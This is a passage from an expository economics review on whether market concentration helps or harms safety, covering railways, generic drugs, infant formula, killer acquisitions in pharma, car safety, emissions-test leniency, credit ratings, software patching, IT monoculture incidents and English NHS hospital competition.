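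The tests of these channels also omit the controls for national changes over time. Without those controls, the estimated yearly effect of concentration is about three times as large, so anything that rose or fell steadily over those decades could look like a channel. Of these channels, only capital spending is clearly a form of safety investment. If a merger prevents accidents because cars no longer change hands between companies, the railway operates differently, but its managers may be no more careful than before.

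Concentration had no detectable effect on fatal accidents, but there were fewer than one per state per year, too few for a strong test. The study also gives little weight to harm to outsiders. Its data end in 2016, before a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. The study's method would have counted that derailment as one accident, the same as an accident that did $11,000 of damage to track in a rail yard, and its cost figures exclude the clean-up of hazardous materials. A consolidated railway could therefore have fewer accidents by this measure and still expose people living beside its tracks to more danger.

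## Defects, recalls and inspections in medicines and cars

Patients usually cannot find out which factory made a generic drug, a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired. The market for generics therefore resembles the one Klein and Leffler described, in which buyers cannot check quality and competition pushes prices down towards cost.

### Why generic drugs compete on price

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets companies sell copies of existing drugs in the United States without repeating the original clinical trials if they show that the copy acts in the body as the original does. In his *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025), George Ball of Indiana University explains that approved copies share a design but can differ in how companies make them. One company may have well-trained staff and good raw materials, while another saves money on both.

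The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces minimum manufacturing standards, but its inspections do not measure how far a factory exceeds them. According to FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), hospitals and the groups that negotiate their purchases have little or no information linking a drug to the factory that made it, so they tend to choose on price alone. Some contracts let a purchasing group leave the contract if another manufacturer offers a lower price.

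Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, tested whether competition leads to more defects by comparing recalls with a measure of competition based on the Orange Book, FDA's list of approved drugs. The sample covered 939 recalls by 64 firms between 2002 and 2014, according to a release from the Mendoza College of Business. More competition was associated with more recalls for severe defects, where managers have little choice about recalling the drug, and fewer recalls for minor defects, where they have a lot of choice.

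The two kinds of recall have opposite relationships with competition. If the explanation were that drugs with many competitors are more widely used, or that their makers test them more thoroughly, both kinds should rise with competition. The results fit better with firms that make more mistakes under competition and do not disclose those they can hide. But competition was not randomly assigned, and drugs with many approved versions may differ in other ways. Approvals are also an imperfect measure of competition, since FDA found in 2019 that companies were marketing products under only 39 per cent of their approved generic applications.

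### Shortages in concentrated markets

The FDA blames drug shortages partly on the same lack of information. Its economists examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. Manufacturing or quality problems came before 62 per cent of the shortages, compared with 12 per cent for unexpected demand and 5 per cent for natural disasters. For 86 of the drugs, about half, the economists concluded that manufacturers may have had too little financial incentive to keep selling the drug or to invest in making it reliably.

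| Before the shortage | The 86 drugs | Similar drugs not in shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in revenue | −12.9% | −3.3% |
| Yearly change in price | −2.5% | +2.9% |
| Drug's share of its maker's revenue | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Factory's share of its owner's revenue | 2.6% | 5.8% |

The other 77 drugs showed no such decline in price or revenue, so falling prices cannot explain every shortage. Better evidence that prices matter comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. In work the FDA reviews, Ali Yurukoglu and co-authors found that after Congress cut Medicare's payments for some drugs, shortages rose more for sterile injectable drugs with a larger share of Medicare patients among their users. Because Congress rather than the manufacturers made the cuts, there is one less common reason to doubt that they caused the shortages.

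In one study that FDA cites, 40 per cent of generic drug markets had a single manufacturer, and the median market had two. Manufacturers told FDA that purchasing groups, which have themselves consolidated, have the bargaining power to force prices down, so margins may be lower than such high concentration would normally suggest. If the only two makers of such a drug merged, they would create a monopoly, but the new company would not necessarily have a margin worth protecting.

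Shortages also do not reliably hurt the firms that cause them or benefit the firms that could fill the gap. Only 18 per cent of the drugs had a price increase of at least 50 per cent that lasted six months. Just before each shortage, an average of three companies had permission to sell the drug but were not selling it. The FDA thinks a manufacturer that neglects its factory may face little more than a temporary loss of revenue and reputation.

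### Where factories are, and who inspects them

In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) compared generics that had the same active ingredient, dosage form and method of delivery but were made in different countries. ScienceAlert reports that the study covered 2,443 drugs and that those made in India had 54 per cent more serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation or death, than equivalent drugs made in the United States. According to the Kelley School of Business, drugs that had been on the market for a long time accounted for the difference.

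In IBJ's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India*, John Gray suggests that older drugs fare worse because their prices keep falling and competition to hold down costs intensifies. That fits the reputation models, but the study mainly compares countries, which also differ in oversight. Its data are adverse event reports, which anyone can file whether or not the drug caused the event. Ball, a co-author, argues that random errors in the reports would have hidden a difference instead of creating one. This argument holds only if the errors are unrelated to where a drug is made.

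An alliance of 23 Indian drug companies replied that the same approval standards apply in both countries and that Indian factories face far greater scrutiny, Deccan Herald reports. Ball's testimony casts doubt on how effective that scrutiny has been. The FDA has traditionally given foreign factories weeks or months of notice before an inspection, and American ones little or none. When it tried unannounced inspections in India, the odds that a factory would receive the worst result were nearly 250 per cent higher than in earlier, announced inspections of the same factories. If 10 per cent of the announced inspections had ended that way, about 28 per cent of the unannounced ones would have.

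Outsiders may also be able to speed up detection. Clark-Joseph (2026) told the same Senate committee about independent chemical testing that took weeks to reach a conclusion that had otherwise taken years.

Competition might also work better if buyers could see quality. Ball and co-authors asked consumers and pharmacists to choose between drugs labeled with a country and a quality rating. Respondents clearly preferred a five-star drug from China or India to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. But these choices were made in an experiment, and most of the drugs in FDA's shortage sample were injectables, which hospitals usually buy rather than patients.

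### Infant formula

Manufacturing can also go wrong in a concentrated market with strong brands. In 2022 Abbott sold about 40 per cent of the infant formula in the United States, and one of its factories, in Sturgis, Michigan, made about a fifth of the national supply. That February, Abbott recalled powdered formula from Sturgis and stopped production there after several infants who had consumed its products fell ill with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill newborns.

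FDA inspectors found the bacterium in the factory, along with damaged drying equipment and water leaks. The strains did not match those from the two sick infants for whom samples were available, and Abbott denied that its formula had caused the illnesses. A former employee had sent FDA a complaint in October 2021 alleging that the factory falsified records, but inspectors did not arrive until the end of January.

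Abbott had a valuable brand and a large share of future sales to lose, which should encourage care, according to Klein and Leffler. But parents could not inspect the factory, and many could not easily switch brands. A federal nutrition programme for low-income families paid for about half of all infant formula, and each state gave one manufacturer an exclusive contract in return for rebates. Tariffs and labelling rules kept out most foreign formula.

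One case cannot show whether Abbott would have maintained the factory better if it had faced more rivals. Concentration did make the failure much more harmful, because the other manufacturers could not quickly replace the lost output, and by May shops across the country were running out. It also gives regulators a reason to tolerate poor conditions at a factory when closing it would leave infants without food, and a manufacturer can anticipate their reluctance to close it.

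### Buying a rival's drug to stop it

Concentration can also harm patients by keeping a product off the market, and this harm does not appear in recall statistics. In the early 2000s the drug company Questcor had a monopoly with Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, searched for this pattern among more than 16,000 drug projects. They classed an acquisition as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease through the same biological mechanism. After an acquisition, overlapping projects had a 13.4 per cent chance each year of showing continued development, compared with 17.5 per cent for the rest, a relative drop of 23.4 per cent. That gap would arise if buyers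 ended just under a quarter of the overlapping projects and developed the others at the normal rate. Most acquisitions do not overlap, so Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the share of killer acquisitions in the whole sample is lower, at 5.3 to 7.4 per cent, or 46 to 63 a year.

The drop in development occurred mainly where the buyer's drug had few competitors and years left on its patent. Purchases of companies with overlapping drugs also clustered just below the price at which companies must notify the antitrust authorities.

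Barnett (2023), in *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined*, offers more innocent explanations for why buyers drop acquired drugs. A company may buy a similar drug as a backup and later drop it because its own works better, or it may use what it learned from the acquired project to improve its own. Cunningham and colleagues had looked for such reuse and found little. Buyers' later drugs did not chemically resemble the abandoned ones, and only 22 per cent of the acquired firms' inventors later worked for the buyer. Barnett answers that these checks would miss the reuse of other things, such as clinical data. The backup explanation is harder to dismiss, though it does not obviously explain why projects stop mostly when the buyer has few competitors.

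The number of medicines lost to killer acquisitions is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 13 more drug projects a year would continue without these acquisitions. Most drug projects fail, however, and Barnett cites legal scholar Amy Madl's estimate that at most one of these additional projects a year would reach patients.

*Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission, examined individual deals rather than averages. It had enough information on 3,193 pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences as well as mergers. Of these, 240 involved closely overlapping projects. In 89 of the 240 (37 per cent, or less than 3 per cent of all the deals), one of the projects then stopped for no clear technical or safety reason. Even these 89 cases are suspicious but unproven, because public records rarely show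 why a company abandoned a drug.

Cunningham and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, partly because some start-ups hope to be bought. The estimates count projects but don't show whether the abandoned drugs would have been safer than those already on sale.

### Car safety before and after 1966

In the 1950s General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made about nine in ten of the cars sold in the United States. Each could have spread the cost of a safer design over a huge number of vehicles, which favours safety in Daughety and Reinganum's fixed-cost model. Yet most of their cars came without seat belts or padded dashboards and had rigid steering columns that could crush a driver's chest.

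Ford tried to compete on safety with its 1956 models. Its "Lifeguard" package included stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to absorb some of the force of a crash, with seat belts and dashboard padding as options. General Motors' Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety does not sell. The sales figures were weak evidence for this, since Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before. Some accounts hold that General Motors executives urged Ford to drop the campaign. If so, having few rivals made it easier to prevent competition on safety. The Justice Department later accused the same companies of agreeing not to compete over emission controls.

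In 1966, after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* drew attention to dangerous designs, Congress authorised federal safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects. Because the standards applied to every company, complying with them did not mean losing sales to a cheaper, less safe rival. Deaths per 100 million miles of driving fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 3.3 in 1980. However, the rate had already fallen a long way before the law, and lower speed limits also saved lives in the 1970s.

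Published crash tests later gave companies a reason to go beyond the minimum. The federal government began releasing results in 1979, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, added a tougher frontal test in 1995. In 2012 the Institute introduced a test in which only the driver's-side front corner of the car hits a barrier. The first 11 models tested were all luxury or near-luxury cars, and only three earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers redesigned their cars to do better, but some strengthened only the driver's side. The Institute then began testing the passenger's side as well. Competition had improved the protection that buyers could compare, but for a time some manufacturers neglected similar protection on the passenger's side, for which buyers had no ratings.

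Foreign companies also brought some safety features to the American market. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design. But many imported cars were small, and small cars protect their occupants less well in collisions with heavier vehicles. Imports reached about a quarter of the market around 1980, soon after federal standards tightened and just as crash-test results began to appear, so we cannot tell from the industry's history how much foreign competition contributed to safety. The history does show that an oligopoly with high sales per firm could neglect known precautions for years.

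### When customers want a lenient inspector

Car buyers generally want a car that protects them, but people who pay for an inspection often just want to pass, even if that puts others at risk. More competition gives these customers more places to look for a lenient inspector and inspectors a stronger reason to be lenient.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem with 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not attract drivers by charging less. Most also sold repairs or other services, and a driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return the following year. Mechanics could cheat by erasing a car's record of faults before the test, or by testing another car of the same model in its place.

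Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. About 93 per cent of cars passed, so the smallest estimate implies that one more competitor reduced the number of failures by about 1 per cent. If every station in the state had gained one competitor, roughly 5,000 more cars a year would have passed.

The effect is small, but several checks suggest that competition caused it. Stations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition had a larger effect on cars from before the 2001 model year, for which the rules made it easier to erase faults without getting caught. It had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched stations. New stations were the most likely to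 become lenient in response to competition, which suggests that they used leniency to win their first customers. The people who breathed the extra pollution had no say in which station a driver chose.

Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a company is to default on its debts, have a similar conflict of interest. The company usually pays for the rating, while investors rely on it without paying. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

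Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. As Fitch's share increased, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less well. In one estimate, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ones when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

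The reputation models offer an explanation, since it may take years to show that a rating was wrong, and Fitch's growth may have reduced the older agencies' future profits. Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict. They found that accounting data predicted defaults as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others. They also got similar results when they used Fitch's share in 1995 to predict its later growth.

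However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the evidence with a different correction for unobserved differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The case that competition corrupts inspectors is therefore stronger for emissions tests, where the stations without outside customers serve as a comparison group, which the rating industry lacks.

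## How software makers respond to security flaws

For many software security flaws, researchers know the exact day the company first learned of the problem, which recall records for drugs and cars seldom show. People who find a flaw often report it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software, and record the date. The vendor then releases a patch, an update that removes the flaw, on another known date. The time to patch is the interval between the two dates.

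Thousands of software flaws come to light every year, so researchers can study patching without waiting for rare disasters. Each day of delay leaves customers open to attack, but faster patching takes engineers away from building new features. Time to patch doesn't measure how many flaws the product had to begin with, however. *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a model in which the firm that offers customers more value does so by releasing a buggier product early and then spending more on patches, so fast patching can go together with a hasty release. A monopolist in the model releases a product with fewer bugs, but later than would be best for society.

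### Vendors that share a flaw

Many companies build on the same code, so one flaw can turn up in many products. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) tests whether vendors patch faster when more of them share a flaw, and whether it matters if the other vendors are direct rivals.

Suppose a flaw in code for opening images affects two email programs and a printer. If one email company releases its patch first, customers of the other can see that their vendor is slower, and some may leave. The printer company competes with neither, but its patch also puts pressure on both, because attackers can compare the old and new printer software, work out what changed, and use the flaw against anyone who has not yet fixed it.

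Competition and the threat of disclosure both led software makers to release patches sooner. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) estimated that competition brought a patch forward by about 52 days and the threat of disclosure by about 24. The paper is an early version of the work, so the final estimates may differ.

The early version also gives some support to the fixed-cost argument for larger firms. One patch serves every copy sold, and vendors with 10 per cent more sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner. If each further 10 per cent had the same effect, a merger that doubled a vendor's sales would speed up patching by about 18 days, much less than the 52 days attributed to competition.

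The strength of this design is that the number of vendors sharing a flaw depends largely on which vendors happened to reuse the same code, not on how careful they are. But shared flaws may also be easier to fix because vendors can copy each other's repairs, which would speed up patches even if no vendor feared losing customers. Vendors in different markets can copy repairs too, so any further speedup when vendors are direct rivals is better evidence that competition has an effect.

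Even with this pressure, some vendors release patches much later than others. Lin, Hassan and Adams found that, for some groups of flaws affecting several vendors, the median gap between the first and last patch ranged from 35 days to more than a year.

### Fewer browsers, faster patches

Web browser vendors seem to respond to security flaws faster when the market is more concentrated. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, found this pattern in browser patches from 2009 to 2018, though the benefit weakened when a vendor became very dominant.

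A working-paper version, *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017), covers 586 cases from 2007 to 2016 in which one of three research programmes reported a flaw to a browser's vendor. Patches took 100 days on average. They arrived about 5 days sooner when there was one fewer competitor, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 days. A 1,000-point rise in the HHI was associated with patches arriving about 8.5 days sooner. These estimates control for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the software, differences between vendors and a steady trend over time.

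Losing one competitor lengthened the time to patch by about 21 per cent for a vendor with at least 40 per cent of the market, but shortened it by about 7 per cent for other vendors. Only 13 per cent of the cases involved a vendor that large, and a second statistical method gave an estimate too imprecise to rule out chance.

Jo explains the pattern with a model in which browsers are free and users choose them by security. Let n be the number of vendors, B the share of users who never switch, a the revenue from each user, and φ the cost of security. Each vendor then chooses a security level of

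√[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ].

| Number of vendors | Security of each, compared with two vendors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 8 | 66% |

In this model, a monopolist invests nothing in security because it has no rival to take users from. Once there are two vendors, each additional one reduces the number of users that a given improvement can attract. A merger that reduces the number of vendors from three to two therefore raises security slightly, but a merger from two to one eliminates it. Loyal users also weaken the incentive to invest. If half of all users never switch, every vendor's security falls by 29 per cent.

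The data test the model less strongly than 586 independent cases would. All browsers face the same number of competitors at any given time, so the estimate relies on comparisons across only 40 quarters. Anything else that changed patching habits during those years could distort it, unless the change followed the steady trend. About three-quarters of the flaws were in Internet Explorer, so the result mostly reflects how Microsoft maintained that browser.

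Other factors seem to affect patching speed more than the loss of a competitor does. Mozilla, a non-profit, patched Firefox about 24 days sooner than Microsoft patched Internet Explorer. Flaws that became public within the reporting programme's usual deadline were patched about 49 days sooner than other flaws, although part of this gap probably arises because the programmes publish a flaw once a patch is out. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors also patch faster under legislative pressure.

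### Can both findings be right?

Arora and colleagues measure competition by comparing flaws that a vendor shares with rivals to flaws that it does not. Jo uses the number of firms in a market or the market's HHI, neither of which shows how hard the firms compete. Arora and colleagues provide stronger evidence on whether rivalry makes a vendor fix flaws faster, but they do not show what would happen if a merger removed a vendor.

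The products also make money in different ways. Arora and colleagues studied a wide range of software, while browsers are free and make money from advertising or from search engines that pay for traffic. De Cornière and Taylor's *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (*Marketing Science*, 2024) shows why this could matter. In their model, hackers prefer to target companies with many customers, so each new customer slightly raises the risk for the others.

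When companies charge for their products, a company that cuts its price becomes a bigger target for attackers as it grows, so it gains fewer customers than it otherwise would. This risk discourages price cuts. Better security would make price cuts more effective and intensify price competition, so both companies hold back on security to keep prices up. Companies funded by advertising don't charge users, so they have no such reason to hold back, and they can use security to attract users who take it into account.

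The next table uses the model's equations to calculate the share of vulnerabilities that each company fixes in an example where half of users can judge security and the main costs and benefits all equal 1. The single company is the same size as each of the two competitors, and the ideal share is 60 per cent.

| How the product earns money | One company | Two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | 60% | 37% |
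| Advertisers pay | 50% | 54% |

In the table, competition lowers security for paid products and raises it for free ones, the opposite of what the two studies found. But the table compares one company with two, while Jo's browser market always had between four and eight. In Jo's model, security rises from one vendor to two and falls only after that. For paid products, de Cornière and Taylor find that a third company of equal size raises security again, because each company then has less influence on its rivals' prices. Arora and colleagues' result would fit this if most of their markets already had several vendors. The difference between paid and free products is therefore a possible explanation, but neither study tests it.

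Arora and colleagues' data end in 2003 and Jo's in 2018. But by 2026, AI tools had multiplied the number of flaws reported to vendors, and repairs lagged behind. A vendor that receives 100 reports a month and can repair 60 adds 480 flaws to its backlog in a year, however strong its competition. Engineering capacity then matters more, which may favour large vendors. A study that includes only repaired flaws, as Jo's does, would miss this backlog.

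### When one fault reaches everyone

Even if a dominant vendor patches quickly, a single flaw in its software can expose all its customers at once. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, made this argument about Microsoft, whose Windows system accounted for 94 per cent of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, spread fast because nearly every machine had the same weaknesses. Backup computers do not help if they run the same software, so the report recommended using a variety of systems. Its publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case, but the argument holds even if the dominant vendor is careful.

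Critics replied that hackers attack anything popular. An analyst in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* pointed out that Macintosh users had regular virus problems when Apple's market share was larger. This suggests that any popular system will attract attacks, but one attack would still reach fewer computers if users were divided among several systems.

Suppose that 100 hospitals depend on one software vendor, which has a 10 per cent chance each year of a fault that shuts all of them down. If five vendors with the same risk and independent faults serve 20 hospitals each, the expected number of hospital shutdowns is still 10 a year. The chance that at least some hospitals shut down in a given year rises from 10 to 41 per cent, but the chance that all 100 do falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. Even if the single vendor halved its risk by taking more care, a total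 shutdown would still be 5,000 times as likely as with five vendors. The same arithmetic applies to any component that many organisations share, including an AI model.

Large providers have some security advantages. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, note that an antivirus company with more users sees new malicious programs sooner. But large providers also attract more attacks. In one of their examples, a small company stops 75 per cent of attacks and a large provider stops 99.9 per cent. If each faces one attack, the small company is safer handing its security to the provider. But if the provider faces more than 287 attacks where the small company would have faced one, the provider's chance of stopping them all drops below 75 per cent.

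Microsoft released a patch two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but many organisations had not installed it. The attackers locked about 200,000 devices in more than a hundred countries and demanded payment. Microsoft's response would still count as a success in a study of how quickly vendors release patches.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose software protects computers against intruders, sent its customers a faulty configuration file. The file required 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, and the mismatch crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at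 $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft.

CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed fewer than 1 per cent of Windows computers, and the company had several large competitors, including Microsoft. The HHI would therefore have been a poor guide to this danger, which arose because so many airlines, banks and hospitals had chosen the same product. CrowdStrike had not tested the update on a small group of customers first, a precaution it later adopted. In November 2024 it reported that it was still retaining 97 per cent of its subscription revenue from existing customers, so few had responded by leaving.

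### Microsoft's security culture

In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge proof of identity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. It said Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

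The Board found that other large cloud companies had precautions that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic system to take over. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using detailed activity records that customers had to pay extra for.

Microsoft had strong competitors in cloud computing, but many government offices relied on its email and office software and could not easily switch. This fits Jo's model, in which loyal users weaken the incentive to invest in security. Yet the Board also urged Microsoft to put security ahead of new features, which suggests that pressure to add features may have contributed to its weak security. Microsoft responded after public criticism, without a visible loss of customers. By September 2024, it said it had assigned the equivalent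 of 34,000 full-time engineers to security.

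## Reforms that changed competition among hospitals, reactors and banks

When legislators change how much competition an industry faces, they rarely do so because of one firm's safety record, so their reforms can give better evidence of how competition affects safety than a simple comparison of concentrated and competitive markets. England changed its rules on hospital competition twice in fifteen years. Many American states exposed nuclear reactors to market prices, and a nineteenth-century law made it cheaper to open a bank in some towns than in others.

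### Two rounds of competition among English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) funds almost all hospital care in England from taxes, and treatment is free for patients. Local health authorities ran the hospitals until 1991, when a reform turned the authorities into buyers of care and the hospitals into separate public organisations that competed for contracts. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010) explain that buyers and hospitals could negotiate over price and quality, but that information about quality was extremely limited.

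Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, compared death rates after heart attacks during the 1990s across areas and over time as competition varied. Care appeared worse where competition was stronger. Researchers often judge hospitals by heart-attack deaths because good treatment makes a large difference to survival, and because ambulances take these patients to the nearest hospital, so the sickest cannot seek out the best one.

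*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) suggests that hospitals facing competition may have moved resources into shortening waiting times and other improvements that buyers could easily see. That would fit the models in which competition rewards visible quality at the expense of hidden quality. But most researchers think the 1990s market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change, and studies disagree about whether competition lowered prices. If hospitals had little to gain from winning contracts, some other difference between areas with many hospitals and areas with few may explain part of the gap in deaths.

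A new government discouraged competition after 1997, then brought it back in a different form. From January 2006, family doctors had to offer patients who needed planned hospital care a choice of five providers. Over the same period, the government replaced negotiated prices with a national tariff, under which every hospital received a fixed amount for each type of treatment, adjusted for factors such as local wages and how ill the patient was. Hospitals earned more by attracting more patients, but they could not do so by charging less.

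Patients rarely have the same operation twice, so they can't easily punish a bad hospital by going elsewhere next time. But a family doctor refers many patients over the years, learns how earlier ones fared, and can send later ones elsewhere. This gives hospitals the kind of repeat customer that Klein and Leffler's model of reputation requires.

### What happened to death rates after 2006

The reform applied to every hospital in England at once, so Gaynor and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. They instead compared hospitals that the reform exposed to different amounts of competition. A hospital in Manchester has rivals that its patients can easily reach, while one in a remote rural area has few, even if patients are legally free to choose. The study followed 162 hospitals, each averaging about 68,000 patients a year, and compared 2003 with 2007.

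Good hospitals draw patients from further away, which changes how concentrated their markets appear. To avoid this problem, Gaynor and colleagues predicted where patients would go from distance and other characteristics unrelated to the quality of care, and calculated each hospital's HHI from those predictions. The table shows their estimates for a hospital whose HHI was 10 per cent lower after the reform.

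| Outcome | Effect of a 10% lower HHI |
|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital within 28 days of a heart attack | 2.5% fewer |
| Deaths in hospital from all causes | 0.7% fewer |
| Average length of stay | 2.5% shorter |
| Spending per patient | no detectable change |
| Infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium | no detectable change |
| Long waits for treatment | no detectable change |

About 13 in 100 heart-attack patients aged 55 or over died in hospital, so a 2.5 per cent reduction in those deaths saves about one life for every 300 patients. A smaller effect on all deaths is to be expected, because many patients die of conditions that better care could not have cured. Hospital concentration also fell only slightly between the two years, by an average of 118 points on the index, or about 3 per cent. Gaynor and colleagues valued the resulting reduction in deaths at £227 million, compared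 with NHS spending of about £100 billion a year.

Cooper and colleagues used records of individual heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008 and looked for a change in the trend after mid-2006. Death rates then fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster in places where competition was one standard deviation stronger. Gaynor and colleagues estimate 0.33 points from their own data. The agreement is weak confirmation because both teams studied the same reform, mostly the same hospitals and the same cause of death. Anything else that improved heart-attack care in cities during those years would have biased both estimates.

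### Objections and later studies

People having heart attacks do not choose their hospital, but both teams argue that competition for planned operations pushed managers to run the whole hospital better, and that heart-attack death rates reflect the improvement. Cooper and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, which found that hospitals facing more competition tended to be better managed. It also found that hospitals with management scores one standard deviation higher had heart-attack death rates 0.66 percentage points lower. These findings make the explanation plausible, but neither team observed managers responding to the reform.

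Patients may also not have had a real choice, since only 45 per cent of those in a government survey recalled being offered one. But some patients or their doctors apparently did respond to quality. Hospitals with low death rates in 2003 gained more patients by 2007 than hospitals with high ones, and more of their patients travelled past a nearer hospital to reach them.

Gaynor and colleagues also tested whether competitive areas were already improving faster. They found no effect when they pretended the reform had happened between 2001 and 2003. They got similar results after allowing for local wages and ambulance speed. These checks cannot rule out a separate change that began after 2003. The heart-attack result also depends partly on adjustments for patients' age, health and other factors. Without them, the estimate for deaths in hospital falls by more than half and is no longer distinguishable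 from zero, although the estimate for deaths from all causes becomes larger.

Later studies have measured other kinds of care and reached conflicting results. *Does hospital competition reduce rates of patient harm in the English NHS?* (Whitehouse and Schiraldi, 2019) describes two that found harm from competition. Matthew Skellern found that competition may have worsened the results of planned operations, measured by patients' own reports of their health before and after. He argues that hospitals improved emergency care at the expense of planned care. Giuseppe Moscelli and co-authors found that hospitals with more rivals had higher death rates among patients with strokes or broken hips. The gap shrank over time, but apparently not because of the introduction of choice.

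Whitehouse and Schiraldi found that more patients came to harm in hospital departments that had fewer rivals. They used a survey of whether patients in 2013–15 had suffered a fall, a pressure ulcer, a blood clot or a urinary infection in hospital, and about 2.8 per cent had. They compared departments run by the same organisation, since a hospital may have several rivals for childbirth but only one for cancer treatment. Whitehouse worked for the Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers between British hospitals.

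Their main estimate is that a merger removing one competitor would raise the rate of harm by 41 per cent in the median department. A merger that left no competitors would raise it by an estimated 182 per cent. Both estimates assume that the merger brings no clinical benefits to offset the loss of competition.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Whitehouse and Schiraldi also estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the HHI would raise deaths in hospital by 129 per cent in the median department, whereas Gaynor and colleagues estimate 0.7 per cent for the same rise. The two studies define markets and outcomes differently, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Percentage changes are also unstable when few patients die in the first place. With a different statistical model, the 41 per cent estimate falls to 20 per cent. The main estimate is significant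 only at the 10 per cent level if the researchers allow results to be correlated across departments of the same hospital organisation over the whole period.

Comparing departments within one organisation removes the influence of its overall management. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also excludes improvements in management, which are supposed to explain the fall in heart-attack deaths. The three studies that favour competition therefore don't all support the same account of how it works.

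Competition may also matter less to hospitals than regulation does. The Competition and Markets Authority found that hospital boards discussed regulatory matters much more often than competition. Most of the hospital mergers that British competition authorities had reviewed since 2010 left a local area with one or two hospital organisations, but the authorities had blocked only one merger.

### Why fixed prices matter

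A hospital with a fixed price has a financial reason to improve care if

(price − cost of treating one more patient) × extra patients attracted > cost of the improvement.

Suppose the NHS pays £5,000 for an operation that costs £4,000 in staff time and materials, and that £200,000 of extra nursing would attract 300 more patients. The hospital would earn an extra £300,000 from those patients, more than the nursing costs. At a price of £4,200 it would earn only £60,000, and at £3,900 it would lose £100 on each new patient.

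When hospitals have more rivals nearby, more patients would switch for better care. If prices are fixed above cost, the margin on each patient stays the same, so competition strengthens the incentive to improve quality. If hospitals negotiate prices, competition also lowers prices and margins, which weakens that incentive, so economic theory makes no general prediction about quality.

American hospitals provide some evidence on this condition, because Medicare pays them fixed prices for older patients. Most studies find that heart-attack patients survive more often where hospitals compete. Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town, however, found higher death rates in competitive markets in the Los Angeles area. They argue that Medicare paid California's hospitals less than it cost to treat heart attacks. If so, hospitals there had no reason to compete for these patients.

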